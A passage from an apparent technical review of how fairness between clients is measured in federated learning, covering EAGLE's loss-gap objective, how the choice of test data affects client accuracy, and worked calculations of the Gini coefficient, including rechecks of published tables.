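The large effect of those five rounds suggests that much of the collapse came from the start of training, when an average of very different local models performs poorly. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about whether a fully trained global model would beat training alone. FedUCA, the method Yashwanth and colleagues propose, chooses the averaging weights to satisfy as many clients as possible. It reached 66.9% on the same split with 53% participation, so clients still turned down the global model almost half the time.

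Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) point out in *Benefits of the Federation?* that participation can be compulsory for political or economic reasons. When clients cannot leave, a low dropout rate does not show whether they benefit, so the evaluator has to measure the baseline.

### EAGLE and equal gaps in loss

*Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) turns equal gain into a training objective, using loss instead of accuracy. The paper's method, EAGLE, is also a response to methods that try to equalise the clients' losses.

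They argue against equal loss because it makes every client do at least as badly as the client with the hardest task would do with its own best model. Let $F_k^*$ be the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type can reach on client *k*'s data. If all clients have the same loss, that loss must be at least the largest $F_k^*$.

They illustrate this with three clients that each separate two classes of points in a plane. The classes are far apart at the first client and overlap at the others, so the best possible accuracies are about 99.8%, 76% and 56%. Equal accuracy would therefore limit the first client to 56%. Two methods that favour clients with high loss, q-FFL and AFL, raised the first client's loss to match the third's.

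These clients differ in how hard their classes are to separate, not in their class mix. But label skew also makes the lowest achievable losses unequal. Erraji and colleagues split EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, over ten clients. The lowest achievable losses varied more between clients under strong label skew (α = 0.1) than with nearly IID data.

EAGLE tries to equalise the loss gap, $g_k(w) = F_k(w) - F_k^*$, where $F_k(w)$ is the global model's loss on client *k*. With $K$ clients, it minimises

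$$J(w) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_k(w) + \frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)}\sum_k\sum_{j\neq k}\big(g_k(w)-g_j(w)\big)^2$$

The first term is the average loss, with all clients counted equally whatever their size. The second is 2λ times the sample variance of the gaps, so a larger λ puts more weight on making the gaps equal.

1. Each client first trains a model alone until its loss stops falling or it reaches a limit on epochs. This gives an estimate of $F_k^*$.
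2. The server sends each client the global model and a multiplier $u_k$, which starts at 1.
3. The client computes its gap for that model, then trains as in FedAvg but multiplies every gradient by $u_k$.
4. The client returns its model and its gap. The server averages the models equally and computes new multipliers from the gaps.

The multiplier comes from the gradient of $J$ and simplifies to

$$u_k = 1 + \frac{4\lambda K}{K-1}\,(g_k - \bar g)$$

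where $\bar g$ is the average gap. A client with a larger gap than average gets a larger multiplier. The multiplier can also be negative, and the client then trains to make its own loss worse. With ten clients, this happens when a client's gap is more than 0.225 below the average at λ = 1, or 0.045 below it at λ = 5. The implementation rescales the multipliers to keep training stable, but this does not change their signs.

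In the experiments, Erraji and colleagues measured the gaps on held-out data, so a gap can be negative, which means the client does better with the federation than alone. The table gives averages over four runs on EMNIST at α = 0.1, for a linear model and a small convolutional network (CNN). The worst gap is the largest among the ten clients.

| Method | Linear: worst gap | Linear: variance of gaps | Linear: accuracy | CNN: worst gap | CNN: variance of gaps | CNN: accuracy |
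|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.106 | 0.033 | 69.2% | 0.294 | 0.047 | 84.4% |
| AFL | 0.152 | 0.037 | 68.7% | 0.144 | 0.036 | 84.3% |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 0.104 | 0.032 | 69.2% | 0.097 | 0.028 | 83.5% |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | 0.073 | 0.020 | 68.7% | 0.063 | 0.013 | 84.4% |
| EAGLE, λ = 5 | 0.203 | 0.020 | 65.0% | 0.192 | 0.017 | 82.8% |

At λ = 1, EAGLE had the smallest worst gap and the most equal gaps, with little or no loss of accuracy. The improvement for the worst-served client is uncertain, especially with the linear model, where the worst gap was only 0.033 smaller than with FedAvg and its standard deviation across the four runs was 0.12 to 0.17. The fall in variance is more convincing because it brought the variance close to FedAvg's level with nearly IID data (0.017 for the linear model and 0.015 for the CNN). Some of the variance at α = 0.1 therefore probably comes from chance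 differences between clients' data or errors in their baselines.

The worst gap averaged above zero for every method in the table, so each method left some client worse off than if it had trained alone in at least one run. With weaker skew, the federation easily beat training alone. FedAvg's worst gap with the linear model was −0.96 at α = 0.5 and −2.08 with nearly IID data.

Pushing for more equality eventually made clients worse off. The clearest case is DirtyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes ambiguous ones, split so that the five clients had different shares of ambiguous images. FedAvg left every client better off than it would have been training alone, with a worst gap of −0.083 and a variance of 0.081. At λ = 3, EAGLE cut the variance to 0.005, but the clients' average gaps then ranged from 0.140 to 0.322, so every client would have done better alone. None of the seven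 values of λ tested on this dataset improved on FedAvg in both the variance and the worst gap. Reports of how equal the gaps are should therefore also give the gaps themselves.

### The people behind a client

Gao, Yao and Wei (2024), in *Anti-Matthew FL*, defend equal performance because gaps between clients can grow after training. A hospital with few resources gets a model that fits its patients badly, which can lead to worse diagnoses and therefore worse data for the next model. They call this a Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer and the poor poorer. Their method limits how far each client may be from the average, both in loss and in bias between groups such as men and women. They accept that well-served clients may have to give up some performance.

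A single training run on a fixed dataset cannot show whether this feedback happens. If it does, it is a reason for raising accuracy at clients where it is low, but not for lowering it elsewhere. In the invented example, client 4 would collect better data under Q, where its accuracy is 62%, than under P, where it is 58%. The feedback would also be a reason against equal gain, because a hospital that makes many wrong diagnoses may collect poor data whether or not its task is harder.

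Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, object to treating clients as the only parties that matter. They reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning and found that several do not say whether a client is a person or an institution, or who suffers when accuracy is low. When the client is a hospital, low accuracy affects its patients. A hospital with 80% accuracy could have 84% for nine-tenths of its patients and 44% for the rest, and comparing hospitals' overall accuracy would not show this difference.

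Taik and colleagues also found that fewer than 10% of the papers tested their methods on data from the intended field. Performance-fairness papers often cite healthcare as their motivation, then split MNIST or CIFAR-10 into artificial clients. In such a split, a rare class of image stands in for a disadvantaged group of people, although misclassifying these images harms no one.

Defenders of parity measures can reply that the server often has no better data. Taik and colleagues acknowledge that it usually cannot see patients' demographic details or what happens to them after a prediction. A client can report its accuracy without sending its records. On phones, the client and the affected person are usually the same, so the objection is weaker there. Even for hospitals, a large difference in accuracy is a warning that some patients may be getting much worse predictions, although equal accuracy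 does not prove that patients are treated equally.

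## Choosing the test data and the model to test

Measured client accuracy depends on which examples the evaluator uses, which model makes the predictions, which clients are included, and when in training the test takes place. Papers differ on all four choices, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two methods.

### Three possible test sets

A test set with the client's own class mix measures how often the model is right on the cases the client sees now. A balanced common test set has equal numbers of every class and is the same for all clients, so it also covers classes that a client rarely or never sees. A third option, which Naseer and Shoaib used, is to restrict the common set to the classes in the client's training data.

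Suppose a client has equal numbers of examples from two of ten classes. Its own model has 95% recall on those two classes and never predicts the other eight. It then scores 95% on both the client's own mix and the restricted common set, but only 0.2 × 95% = 19% on the balanced set.

The first two figures also differ when the client's classes are unequal. If 90% of its examples belong to one class, and the model's recall is 99% on that class and 59% on the other, accuracy on the client's own mix is 95%. Accuracy is 79% on the restricted common set, which weights the two classes equally, and 16% on the balanced set.

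Clients like these are common in experiments. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) includes splits in which each client has only 20% or 30% of the classes, and tests each client on its own private distribution. Testing this way is the natural choice for performance fairness, but classes that are rare in a client's data have little effect on its measured accuracy.

### Class coverage can look like inequality

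Personal models can have very unequal accuracy on balanced data even if each is perfect on its own client's data. For example, if four clients' models classify 1, 2, 3 and 5 of ten classes perfectly and always misclassify the rest, their accuracies on the balanced set are 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%.

The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between two clients' accuracies, divided by twice the mean accuracy. Here it is about 0.30 when averaged over all 16 ordered pairs, including each client paired with itself. When each model is tested on its own client's class mix, all four score 100% and the Gini coefficient is zero. The 0.30 therefore reflects how many classes each client has, and doesn't show that any client is served worse than another.

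Testing each client on its own mix of classes has a different weakness, because some mixes are easier than others. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on two equally common classes but 10% on ten. Always predicting the most common class can score even higher, so papers should report that class's share of the test data beside each client's accuracy.

This effect can make stronger skew look like an improvement. In *Clust-PSI-PFL*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Elbamby and colleagues (2025) grouped 100 clients by class mix and trained a separate model for each group. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose from 75% with IID data to 98% when they sorted the images by class before dividing them among the clients, which leaves a client with little more than one class. A model trained on the pooled data reached only 84%. Accuracy most likely rose because the task became easier, since a model for a group with only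 one class doesn't have to tell classes apart.

This also improves their fairness score, because the score is the average distance of client accuracies from 100%, which is the average error rate. Their reported 37% improvement in fairness comes from a census dataset, where the average error fell from 0.27 with the best competing method to 0.17 with theirs. The standard deviation between clients rose slightly, from 0.17 to 0.18.

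### The same models on two test sets

Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, measured how much the choice of test data affects the results. They split CIFAR-10 over 20 clients at α = 0.1 and tested each client's model on data with that client's class mix and on a balanced set common to all clients. The table gives averages over three seeds, in per cent. In FedRep, clients share the layers that extract features, but each keeps its own output layer. FedROD adds a personal output layer to a shared one, and FedGRC is Lin and colleagues' method.

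| Method | Own class mix | Balanced set | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 44.8 | 45.0 | 21.8 |
| FedRep | 88.3 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| FedROD | 89.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| FedGRC | 73.8 | 73.1 | 63.9 |

At α = 0.1, FedRep is 43 points more accurate than FedAvg on test data with each client's own class mix, but 27 points less accurate on balanced data. Its 18.4% accuracy on balanced data is equivalent to perfect recall on fewer than two classes, and it never recognised a class that was missing from the client's training data. When the skew increased from α = 0.3 to α = 0.1, FedRep's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 88.3% on the clients' own mixes and fell from 30.8% to 18.4% on balanced data.

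For the last column, Lin and colleagues take the lowest of three accuracies for each client: on its own mix of classes, on the classes it lacks, and on its two rarest classes. They then average these values over the lowest quarter of clients. This exposes failures that either average could hide, but it gives failure on a class the client may never encounter the same weight as failure on the data it handles regularly.

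FedAvg's two averages are almost identical because Lin and colleagues weight clients by test set size and the pooled test examples are nearly balanced. With this weighting, the average over clients equals accuracy on the pooled examples. For a single global model, the choice of test set therefore barely changes this average, but it greatly changes the spread between clients.

### The global model or the client's own

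How the spread should be read depends on the test data and the model together.

| Test data | One global model for all | A model for each client |
|---|---|---|
| Own class mix | Spread comes from unequal class recalls | Spread comes from the models and from how easy each mix is |
| Balanced common set | No spread at all | Spread comes largely from class coverage |
| Common set, held classes only | No spread once every client has every class | Spread comes from recall on the held classes and from how many there are |

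FedAvg's Gini coefficient of zero on a common test set therefore results from the test procedure and is not evidence of fairness. Comparing it with a personalised method's Gini coefficient on the same set would favour FedAvg regardless of the training results.

Even under FedAvg, each client has two models in every round, the global model it receives and the copy it trains locally. Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025), in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, test both because many studies of personalisation test only after local training. The received model matters if a client has to use it immediately. They also test each model on the client's own data and on the pooled test sets of all clients.

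Their summary measure adds these two accuracies, so models with different results can get the same score. The personal model in the first example would score 95 + 19 = 114, the same as a model with 57% accuracy on both tests. Those models suit very different clients, so an evaluator should report the two accuracies separately.

*Personalized Federated Learning through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation* (2026) tests the standard methods with their global models and the personalised methods with each client's own model. This matches how people would use the methods, but a personalised method's higher accuracy could come from local training alone, which a FedAvg client could also do.

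*Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* avoids this by testing the locally trained copy for every method, including FedAvg. This makes the comparison fairer to FedAvg, but the paper's FedAvg figures do not measure the global model. Local training after FedAvg can still leave a client with a worse model than it would get by training alone. At the FedISIC client with 814 images, FedAvg followed by local training reached 23.6%, compared with 64.2% for a model trained only on that client's data.

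These percentages are balanced accuracies, which average the recalls of the classes with equal weight. At the client with 94.1% of its images in one class, always predicting that class would give 94.1% ordinary accuracy but only about 17% balanced accuracy over its six classes. However, a few images can strongly affect balanced accuracy. One of those six classes has only about four of the client's 3,954 images (0.1%) but gets a sixth of the weight.

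### Which clients count, and in which round

Testing only the clients that trained in a given round is convenient, but the server has just averaged their updates into the global model, so they are likely to do better than clients that last trained many rounds ago. A small sample can also miss the clients with the lowest accuracy. In an experiment on satellite and aerial images, Lin and colleagues trained 10 of 135 clients per round but tested all 135. A random sample of 10 would have missed all 14 of the lowest-accuracy clients about one time in three.

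The ranking of methods can also depend on whether clients are weighted equally or by size. On FedISIC, training alone gave a higher average balanced accuracy than PAFP-alt, the skin-lesion study's proposed method, when clients were weighted by size (75.6% against 72.3%). When all six clients were weighted equally, PAFP-alt was slightly ahead (67.5% against 66.1%). Equal weights are usually the better choice for a question about clients.

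The choice of training round to test matters because accuracy at a poorly served client can lag behind the average or keep changing. When Naseer and Shoaib trained DistilBERT at α = 0.1, average accuracy passed 75% by round 5, while the worst-served client was still at 2%. Stopping training then because the average looked good would have left that client with a model that was almost always wrong.

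Averaging over rounds reduces the influence of a lucky or unlucky final round, but the result depends on whether the evaluator averages the Gini coefficients or the clients' accuracies. Suppose one client has 90% accuracy and the other has 50%, and they swap places every round. The Gini coefficient is 0.14 in every round, so its average is 0.14. If the evaluator first averages each client's accuracy over an even number of rounds, both clients get 70% and the Gini coefficient is zero, even though one of them has only 50% accuracy in every round.

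Clients use the model from a single round, so the main result should come from that model. The evaluator should choose the round by a rule fixed in advance or by using validation data. Comparing that round's Gini coefficient with the average over the last several rounds can show whether the round was typical.

### A reversal in the FIRMA experiments

Gini coefficients are hard to interpret when the test data are unclear, as they are for FIRMA, a family of federated methods published in May 2026. FIRMA has no server. Each client blends its feature-extracting layers with those of its two neighbours in a ring and keeps its output layer private. The most elaborate version, FibFL++, arranges the ring so that neighbours have dissimilar class mixes.

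The experiments compare three versions of FIRMA with FedAvg, FedRep and another ring method on four image datasets. Each dataset has seven splits: one IID, three Dirichlet, and three in which every client has K main classes. The CIFAR-10 runs used ten clients, 30 rounds and a small fully connected network. The table gives the FedAvg and FedRep results from these runs, with accuracy in per cent.

| Split | FedAvg accuracy | FedRep accuracy | FedAvg Gini | FedRep Gini |
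|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 55.9 | 54.0 | 0.0186 | 0.0112 |
| α = 0.8 | 53.2 | 42.2 | 0.0245 | 0.0919 |
| α = 0.5 | 51.4 | 39.2 | 0.0617 | 0.2107 |
| α = 0.1 | 45.0 | 26.6 | 0.1252 | 0.4815 |
| K = 1 | 52.9 | 72.6 | 0.1068 | 0.0731 |
| K = 2 | 55.1 | 71.7 | 0.0710 | 0.1015 |
| K = 3 | 57.3 | 64.7 | 0.0796 | 0.0947 |

At α = 0.1, FedRep's Gini coefficient is almost four times FedAvg's, and its accuracy is far lower. At K = 1, its Gini coefficient is about a third lower than FedAvg's and its accuracy is far higher, although both splits give clients very uneven class mixes.

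Using different test data for the two kinds of split would explain this. If clients at α = 0.1 had been tested on their own class mixes, always predicting each client's most common class would have given at least 55% accuracy on average, about twice FedRep's score. On Fashion-MNIST, one client had 4,422 training images, all of one class, and its model got every image of the other nine classes wrong, so its test data must have included classes it had never seen. At K = 1, by contrast, FedRep's 72.6% is well above what the same network reached with IID data, which suggests that each client was tested mostly on its main class.

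This is an inference, because the experimental setup does not specify the class mix of each client's test data. The figures for the Dirichlet splits also do not fit a single balanced test set. If one global model were tested on the same set for every client, the Gini coefficient would be exactly zero, but FedAvg's is above zero in every split. Either the clients had different test images, possibly with class mixes unrelated to their training data, or the accuracies are those of the clients' locally trained copies of the model.

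The paper instead attributes FedRep's failure at α = 0.1 to a lack of data, and recommends FedRep only for clients with more than about 1,500 to 2,000 examples of their dominant class. A lack of data may well contribute, since FedRep did worst on the smallest dataset. But the Fashion-MNIST client had more than twice the recommended minimum, and it lacked examples of other classes. Until it is clear which test data were used, neither 0.4815 nor 0.0731 shows how fairly FedRep serves its clients.

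The measured accuracy also depends on which round's model is tested. On the full MNIST dataset at α = 0.1, FibFL++ peaked at about 88% accuracy in round 5 and finished at 65% in round 30.

The paper's main claims also conflict with its tables. According to the abstract, FibFL++ is more accurate than FedAvg in all 12 combinations of dataset and K, by as much as 20.7 points on CIFAR-10 at K = 1. In the tables, it is more accurate in nine of the 12, and its lead on CIFAR-10 at K = 1 is 15.3 points. According to the conclusions, FibFL++ has the lowest Gini coefficient in seven of the 12 combinations, but in the tables FedAvg or FedRep has the lowest in all 12.

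## Computing the Gini coefficient of client accuracies

Economists use the Gini coefficient, which Corrado Gini published in 1912, to measure how unequally income is distributed among a country's people. In federated learning, it measures how unequally accuracy is distributed among clients. Every client counts equally, however much data it has.

### From the Lorenz curve to a single number

The Gini coefficient comes from the Lorenz curve, which shows how much of a total the worst-off hold. For clients, the curve is based on the running total of their accuracies, sorted from lowest to highest. Federation B from the first section had five hospitals with accuracies of 28%, 88%, 93%, 95% and 96%, which sum to 400.

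| Worst-served hospitals | Share of hospitals | Running total | Share of total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 40% | 116 | 29.0% |
| 3 | 60% | 209 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 304 | 76.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 400 | 100% |

The curve joins these points with straight lines, starting from zero. If all five hospitals had the same accuracy, the worst-served 20% would hold 20% of the total, the worst-served 40% would hold 40%, and the curve would be a diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the total area under the diagonal (0.5).

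For federation B, the area under the curve is the sum of five strips, each 0.2 wide, which is 0.4285. The Gini coefficient is therefore (0.5 − 0.4285) / 0.5 = 0.143. For federation A, whose accuracies run from 78% to 82%, the coefficient is 0.010.

It is more natural to interpret the Gini coefficient as an average difference between clients than in terms of shares of total accuracy. Clients do not divide a fixed amount of accuracy, so one hospital can gain without any other losing.

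### The pairwise formula

Take every ordered pair of clients, including each client paired with itself, and average the absolute differences between their accuracies. Dividing by twice the mean accuracy $\bar a$ gives the same number as the Lorenz curve:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |a_i - a_j|}{2n^2\,\bar a}$$

Federation B has ten pairs of hospitals, and their accuracy differences add up to 286 points. The double sum counts each pair twice, so $G$ = 572 / (2 × 25 × 80) = 0.143.

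Sorting the accuracies first avoids going through the pairs. The *i*-th lowest accuracy $a_{(i)}$ is the higher of the two in *i* − 1 pairs and the lower in *n* − *i* pairs. Over all distinct pairs, it therefore enters the sum of differences 2*i* − *n* − 1 times, with a minus sign when that number is negative:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i} (2i-n-1)\,a_{(i)}}{n^2\,\bar a}$$

With five hospitals, the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. For federation B this gives −112 − 176 + 0 + 190 + 384 = 286, the same total as before.

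The time saved by sorting doesn't matter for a hundred clients, which form only 4,950 pairs. But a million phones form about 500 billion pairs, while a laptop can sort a million numbers in about a second or less.

### Two denominators

Each client's difference from itself is zero, so including those *n* pairs lowers the average. A second version of the coefficient leaves them out:

$$G^* = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |a_i - a_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar a} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,G$$

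For federation B, $G^*$ is 0.179, while the unadjusted coefficient is 0.143. $G^*$ is larger by a factor of 1.5 with three clients, 1.25 with five and 1.11 with ten, but by only 1% with a hundred. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021), a paper on income inequality in small samples, attributes this adjustment to Jasso (1979), Deltas (2003) and Davidson (2009).

The two versions also have different maximum values. If one client has all the accuracy and the others have none, $G$ is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.67 for three clients and 0.9 for ten, while $G^*$ is exactly 1. Real results stay well below either limit because no client can exceed 100% accuracy. For a given mean, $G$ is largest when some clients have 100% accuracy and the rest have zero, and it then equals 1 minus the mean. At a mean accuracy of 80%, $G$ cannot exceed 0.2, so Federation B's 0.143 is more than two-thirds of the largest possible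 value.

The correction matters most when the tested clients are a sample from a larger group. Suppose half of a very large number of clients have 90% accuracy and the other half have 50%. The Gini coefficient over all of them is 0.143. If an evaluator tests two clients at random, their accuracies will be equal half the time, and both $G$ and $G^*$ will be zero. The other half of the time, $G$ is 0.143 and $G^*$ is 0.286. $G$ therefore averages 0.071, half the true value, and $G^*$ averages 0.143.

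The corrected version can still be wrong on average, because it divides by a mean that varies from sample to sample. Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, prove that the corrected version is unbiased for values from a gamma distribution, a family of skewed distributions over positive numbers. They also show that it is biased for Poisson and geometric distributions, which describe counts. Accuracies have an upper limit, so they follow none of these distributions exactly, and the correction is only approximate for them.

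The *n*² version also has an argument in its favor. If every hospital in federation B gained a twin with the same accuracy, the Lorenz curve and $G$ would not change ($G$ would stay at 0.143), but $G^*$ would fall from 0.179 to 0.159. When the tested clients are the whole federation, as they often are with hospitals or banks, $G$ is exact and needs no correction. $G^*$ is the better choice for a sample of phones.

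### The average difference between two clients

The corrected version has a simple link to the average difference $D$ between two distinct clients:

$$D = 2\,\bar a\,G^*$$

Pairs of hospitals differ in accuracy by an average of 28.6 points in federation B and 2.0 points in federation A. With the *n*² version, the right-hand side needs an extra factor of *n*/(*n* − 1).

*FedGA* (Liu, 2025) derives this relation and uses it to estimate how the gap between clients changes late in training. In its example, mean accuracy rises from 70% to 71% while the Gini coefficient falls from 0.10 to 0.09. The average difference between clients then falls from 14.0 to 12.8 percentage points, or by about 9%.

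The relation also implies that a lower Gini coefficient does not always mean a smaller gap between clients. If mean accuracy rises by a fifth, for example from 50% to 60%, the Gini coefficient must fall by more than a sixth for the average gap in percentage points to shrink.

### How the measure came into federated learning

*New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) extended four measures of uniformity to personalised models: variance, cosine similarity, entropy and Jain's index, which comes from research on computer networks. The Gini coefficient was not among them. In *A Fair Federated Learning Framework With Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Si and colleagues (2022) proposed it as the measure of fairness between clients and made it part of the training signal for PG-FFL, their method for choosing the weights the server uses to average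 client models.

In one experiment on the effect of skewed data, a network was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, using FedAvg with 100 clients. The area between the Lorenz curve of client accuracies and the diagonal was larger when clients held different classes than when the data were IID.

FedGini, a 2023 training method, and Liu's FedGA followed. FedGA uses the coefficient both to decide when training should start to favour clients with low accuracy and to evaluate the result.

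Published definitions differ in the denominator, which contains *n*² in PG-FFL's formula and *n*(*n* − 1) in FedGA's. Both papers describe 1 as the maximum, reached when a single client gets all the benefit, but only FedGA's formula can reach 1.

### Is independence of scale an advantage?

Sun and colleagues prefer the Gini coefficient to the standard deviation because it does not depend on scale. They compare a network whose clients have accuracies of 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 with one whose clients have 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The first network's standard deviation is ten times smaller, so it looks far fairer, even though the accuracies are in the same proportions. The Gini coefficient is the same for both networks, at 0.056 with *n*² in the denominator or 0.083 with *n*(*n* − 1).

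It is debatable whether the two networks should count as equally fair. The best-served client gets two more correct predictions per hundred than the worst-served client in the first network, and 20 more in the second. Those extra errors affect people, so there is a good case for calling the second network less equal. The second network is also much better for every client, but the mean accuracy already reflects that.

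The coefficient changes when a constant is added to every value, as Vila and Saulo set out. Adding *b* multiplies it by $\bar a/(\bar a + b)$. If the accuracies 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 all rise by 0.1, $G$ falls from 0.056 to 0.049, although the gaps between clients stay the same. The coefficient also depends on whether it is computed from accuracies or error rates. The original accuracies correspond to error rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.222.

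The table converts PG-FFL's published FedAvg results on three datasets into average differences to show how much this affects a conclusion. In the second split of each dataset, clients hold different but overlapping sets of classes, and in the third, no two clients share a class. The last column is 2 × mean × Gini, assuming the corrected version.

| Dataset | Split | Mean accuracy | Gini | Average difference, points |
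|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 67.5% | 0.098 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Overlapping classes | 61.2% | 0.102 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate classes | 45.4% | 0.161 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | IID | 49.3% | 0.130 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Overlapping classes | 46.8% | 0.133 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Separate classes | 31.6% | 0.151 | 9.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IID | 86.9% | 0.032 | 5.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Overlapping classes | 85.0% | 0.063 | 10.7 |
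| Fashion-MNIST | Separate classes | 73.7% | 0.074 | 10.9 |

On CIFAR-100, the Gini coefficient rose by 16% from the IID split to the one with separate classes, but the average difference between clients fell by 26%. The coefficient rose only because mean accuracy fell by a larger percentage than the average difference did. On CIFAR-10, the coefficient rose by 64% and the average difference by about 10%. Fashion-MNIST was the only dataset on which both measures clearly got worse. If the reported values came from the *n*² formula, these comparisons would still hold as long as the number of clients did not change between splits, because every average difference for a dataset would be larger by the same factor.

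The same conversion shows that accuracies in the IID setting differed by 13 points on average between clients on CIFAR-10, although clients with IID data should have almost the same accuracy under a shared model. If the five clients had divided the dataset's 10,000 test images equally, chance alone would have produced an average difference of about 1.2 points. Much smaller test sets could explain the larger difference, as could testing each client's locally trained copy instead of the global model.

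Scale independence does no harm when two methods have the same mean accuracy, because the Gini coefficient and the average difference then rank them the same way. The usual aim is to narrow the gap between clients while keeping the mean about the same. Scale independence becomes a problem when the means differ a lot, which is the case for which Sun and colleagues recommend the Gini coefficient.

### Checking a published table by hand

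One of PG-FFL's experiments is small enough to recalculate in full. It compared PG-FFL with two earlier methods, AFL and q-FFL, on three clients that each held a single class of Fashion-MNIST (shirts, pullovers or T-shirts). With *q* = 0, q-FFL has the same objective as FedAvg and does not favour clients on which the model performs poorly.

For q-FFL, the accuracies were 66.0%, 84.5% and 85.9%, with a mean of 78.8%. The three differences are 18.5, 19.9 and 1.4 points, or 39.8 in total, and counting each pair in both orders doubles this to 79.6. The two versions of the coefficient are then

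$$G = \frac{79.6}{2 \times 9 \times 78.8} = 0.056, \qquad G^* = \frac{79.6}{2 \times 6 \times 78.8} = 0.084$$

The paper reports 0.084, although the formula it prints gives 0.056. The same calculation for the other two methods completes the table.

| Method | Shirts | Pullovers | T-shirts | Gini, *n*² | Gini, *n*(*n* − 1) | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q-FFL, *q* = 0 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 0.056 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
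| AFL | 71.4 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| PG-FFL with FedAvg | 74.2 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.027 |

The AFL row also matches the *n*(*n* − 1) version to three decimal places, so Sun and colleagues almost certainly used that version for both competing methods. The reported value for their own method matches neither version. Rounding the accuracies to one decimal place changes the coefficient by less than 0.001, which is too little to explain the mismatch. The three accuracies in this row agree with the reported mean of 79.1%, so the error is more likely in the coefficient than in the accuracies.

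The value of 0.027 may be an average of coefficients from several training runs. Averaging the accuracies first hides some of the inequality within each run, just as averaging over rounds does. Averaging the coefficients instead could raise the result from 0.024 to 0.027, but it would not normally lower it from 0.035 to 0.027. If this explanation is right, the paper used one denominator for its own method and the other for its competitors. A simple mistake is just as plausible.

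PG-FFL had the most equal accuracies of the three methods, whether we compare the reported Gini coefficients or compute them all with the same formula. Its coefficient is 41% lower than AFL's according to the reported values, but only 22% lower with the same formula. Compared with q-FFL, PG-FFL raised accuracy on shirts by 8.2 points and lowered it by 4.0 on pullovers and 3.3 on T-shirts.

### Gini coefficients of other quantities

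Papers on federated learning also report Gini coefficients of quantities other than client accuracy, and a reader comparing values can easily confuse the two.

A common use of the Gini coefficient is to measure how equally clients take part in training. *Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (Halleryd, Sinaei and colleagues, 2026) applies the *n*² formula to the number of times the server chose each of 20 clients over 350 rounds, with three clients per round. On MNIST, the coefficient averaged 0.47 for a selection rule that favours clients with high loss and 0.59 for one that favours clients whose models represent the data differently from the global model.

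These values are on a different scale from the Gini coefficients of accuracies, for which they would be alarming. The coefficient would be 0.85 if the server always chose the same three clients, and zero if it chose all clients equally often. The model can still perform well for clients that are rarely chosen. The high-loss rule almost never chose some clients with few classes, because the model already had a low loss on their data.

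The Gini coefficient can also measure differences in accuracy between classes. *Client and Training Data Selection for Computationally Efficient Synchronized Federated Learning* (Citir, Nishikawa and Park, 2026) computes it from the global model's accuracy on each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which is the class recall. The coefficient was 0.24 for the paper's own method and 0.28 and 0.35 for two others. The paper does not give a formula, but with 100 classes the choice of denominator makes little difference.

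Under label skew, client accuracies are unequal because class accuracies are unequal, but the coefficient for clients is smaller because each client's accuracy is an average over its classes. By the formula derived earlier for the spread of client accuracies, a coefficient of 0.24 between classes would give roughly 0.04 between clients at their setting of α = 0.3, if α is the parameter for each class. If α is instead the total over all classes, as in the work of Hsu and colleagues that they cite for their data split, the coefficient between clients is about 0.21. Either way, an evaluator cannot tell which of two models is fairer by comparing a coefficient for classes with one for clients.

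In *GLOCALFAIR*, Meerza, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculate the Gini coefficient over the weights of each client's model and use it as a proxy for fairness between demographic groups. They argue that a model biased against one group tends to rely on a few dominant weights. To measure accuracy differences between clients, they instead subtract the lowest accuracy from the highest.

Unlike accuracies, model weights can be negative, and their mean can be close to zero. Dividing by such a mean in the formula can give a Gini coefficient far above 1 or below zero.

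### What to report with the coefficient

A paper that reports a Gini coefficient should state what the coefficient measures, which denominator it uses and how many clients it covers. Readers who know the denominator and the number of clients can convert between versions by multiplying or dividing by *n*/(*n* − 1). The paper should also report mean accuracy, with the same equal weighting of clients, because readers need it to recover the average difference between clients in percentage points. Readers also need to know the model, test data and training round, since each can change the result more than the choice of formula does.

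An adequate report for federation B would read, "We tested the final global model on each hospital's own data. Mean accuracy over all five hospitals was 80.0%, and the average difference between two hospitals was 28.6 points. The Gini coefficient of the five accuracies, computed with the *n*(*n* − 1) version, was 0.179."

If there are several random seeds, it is best to calculate the coefficient separately for each one and report the average and spread. Averaging each client's accuracy over seeds first would hide inequality, and it makes no sense if each seed gives the clients new data, because client 3 in one run is then unrelated to client 3 in the next. Three decimal places are useful, since values for good models are often below 0.05.

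With few clients, the simplest safeguard is to report every client's accuracy. PG-FFL's table lists three accuracies in each row, which made it possible to identify the formula and find the inconsistent value.

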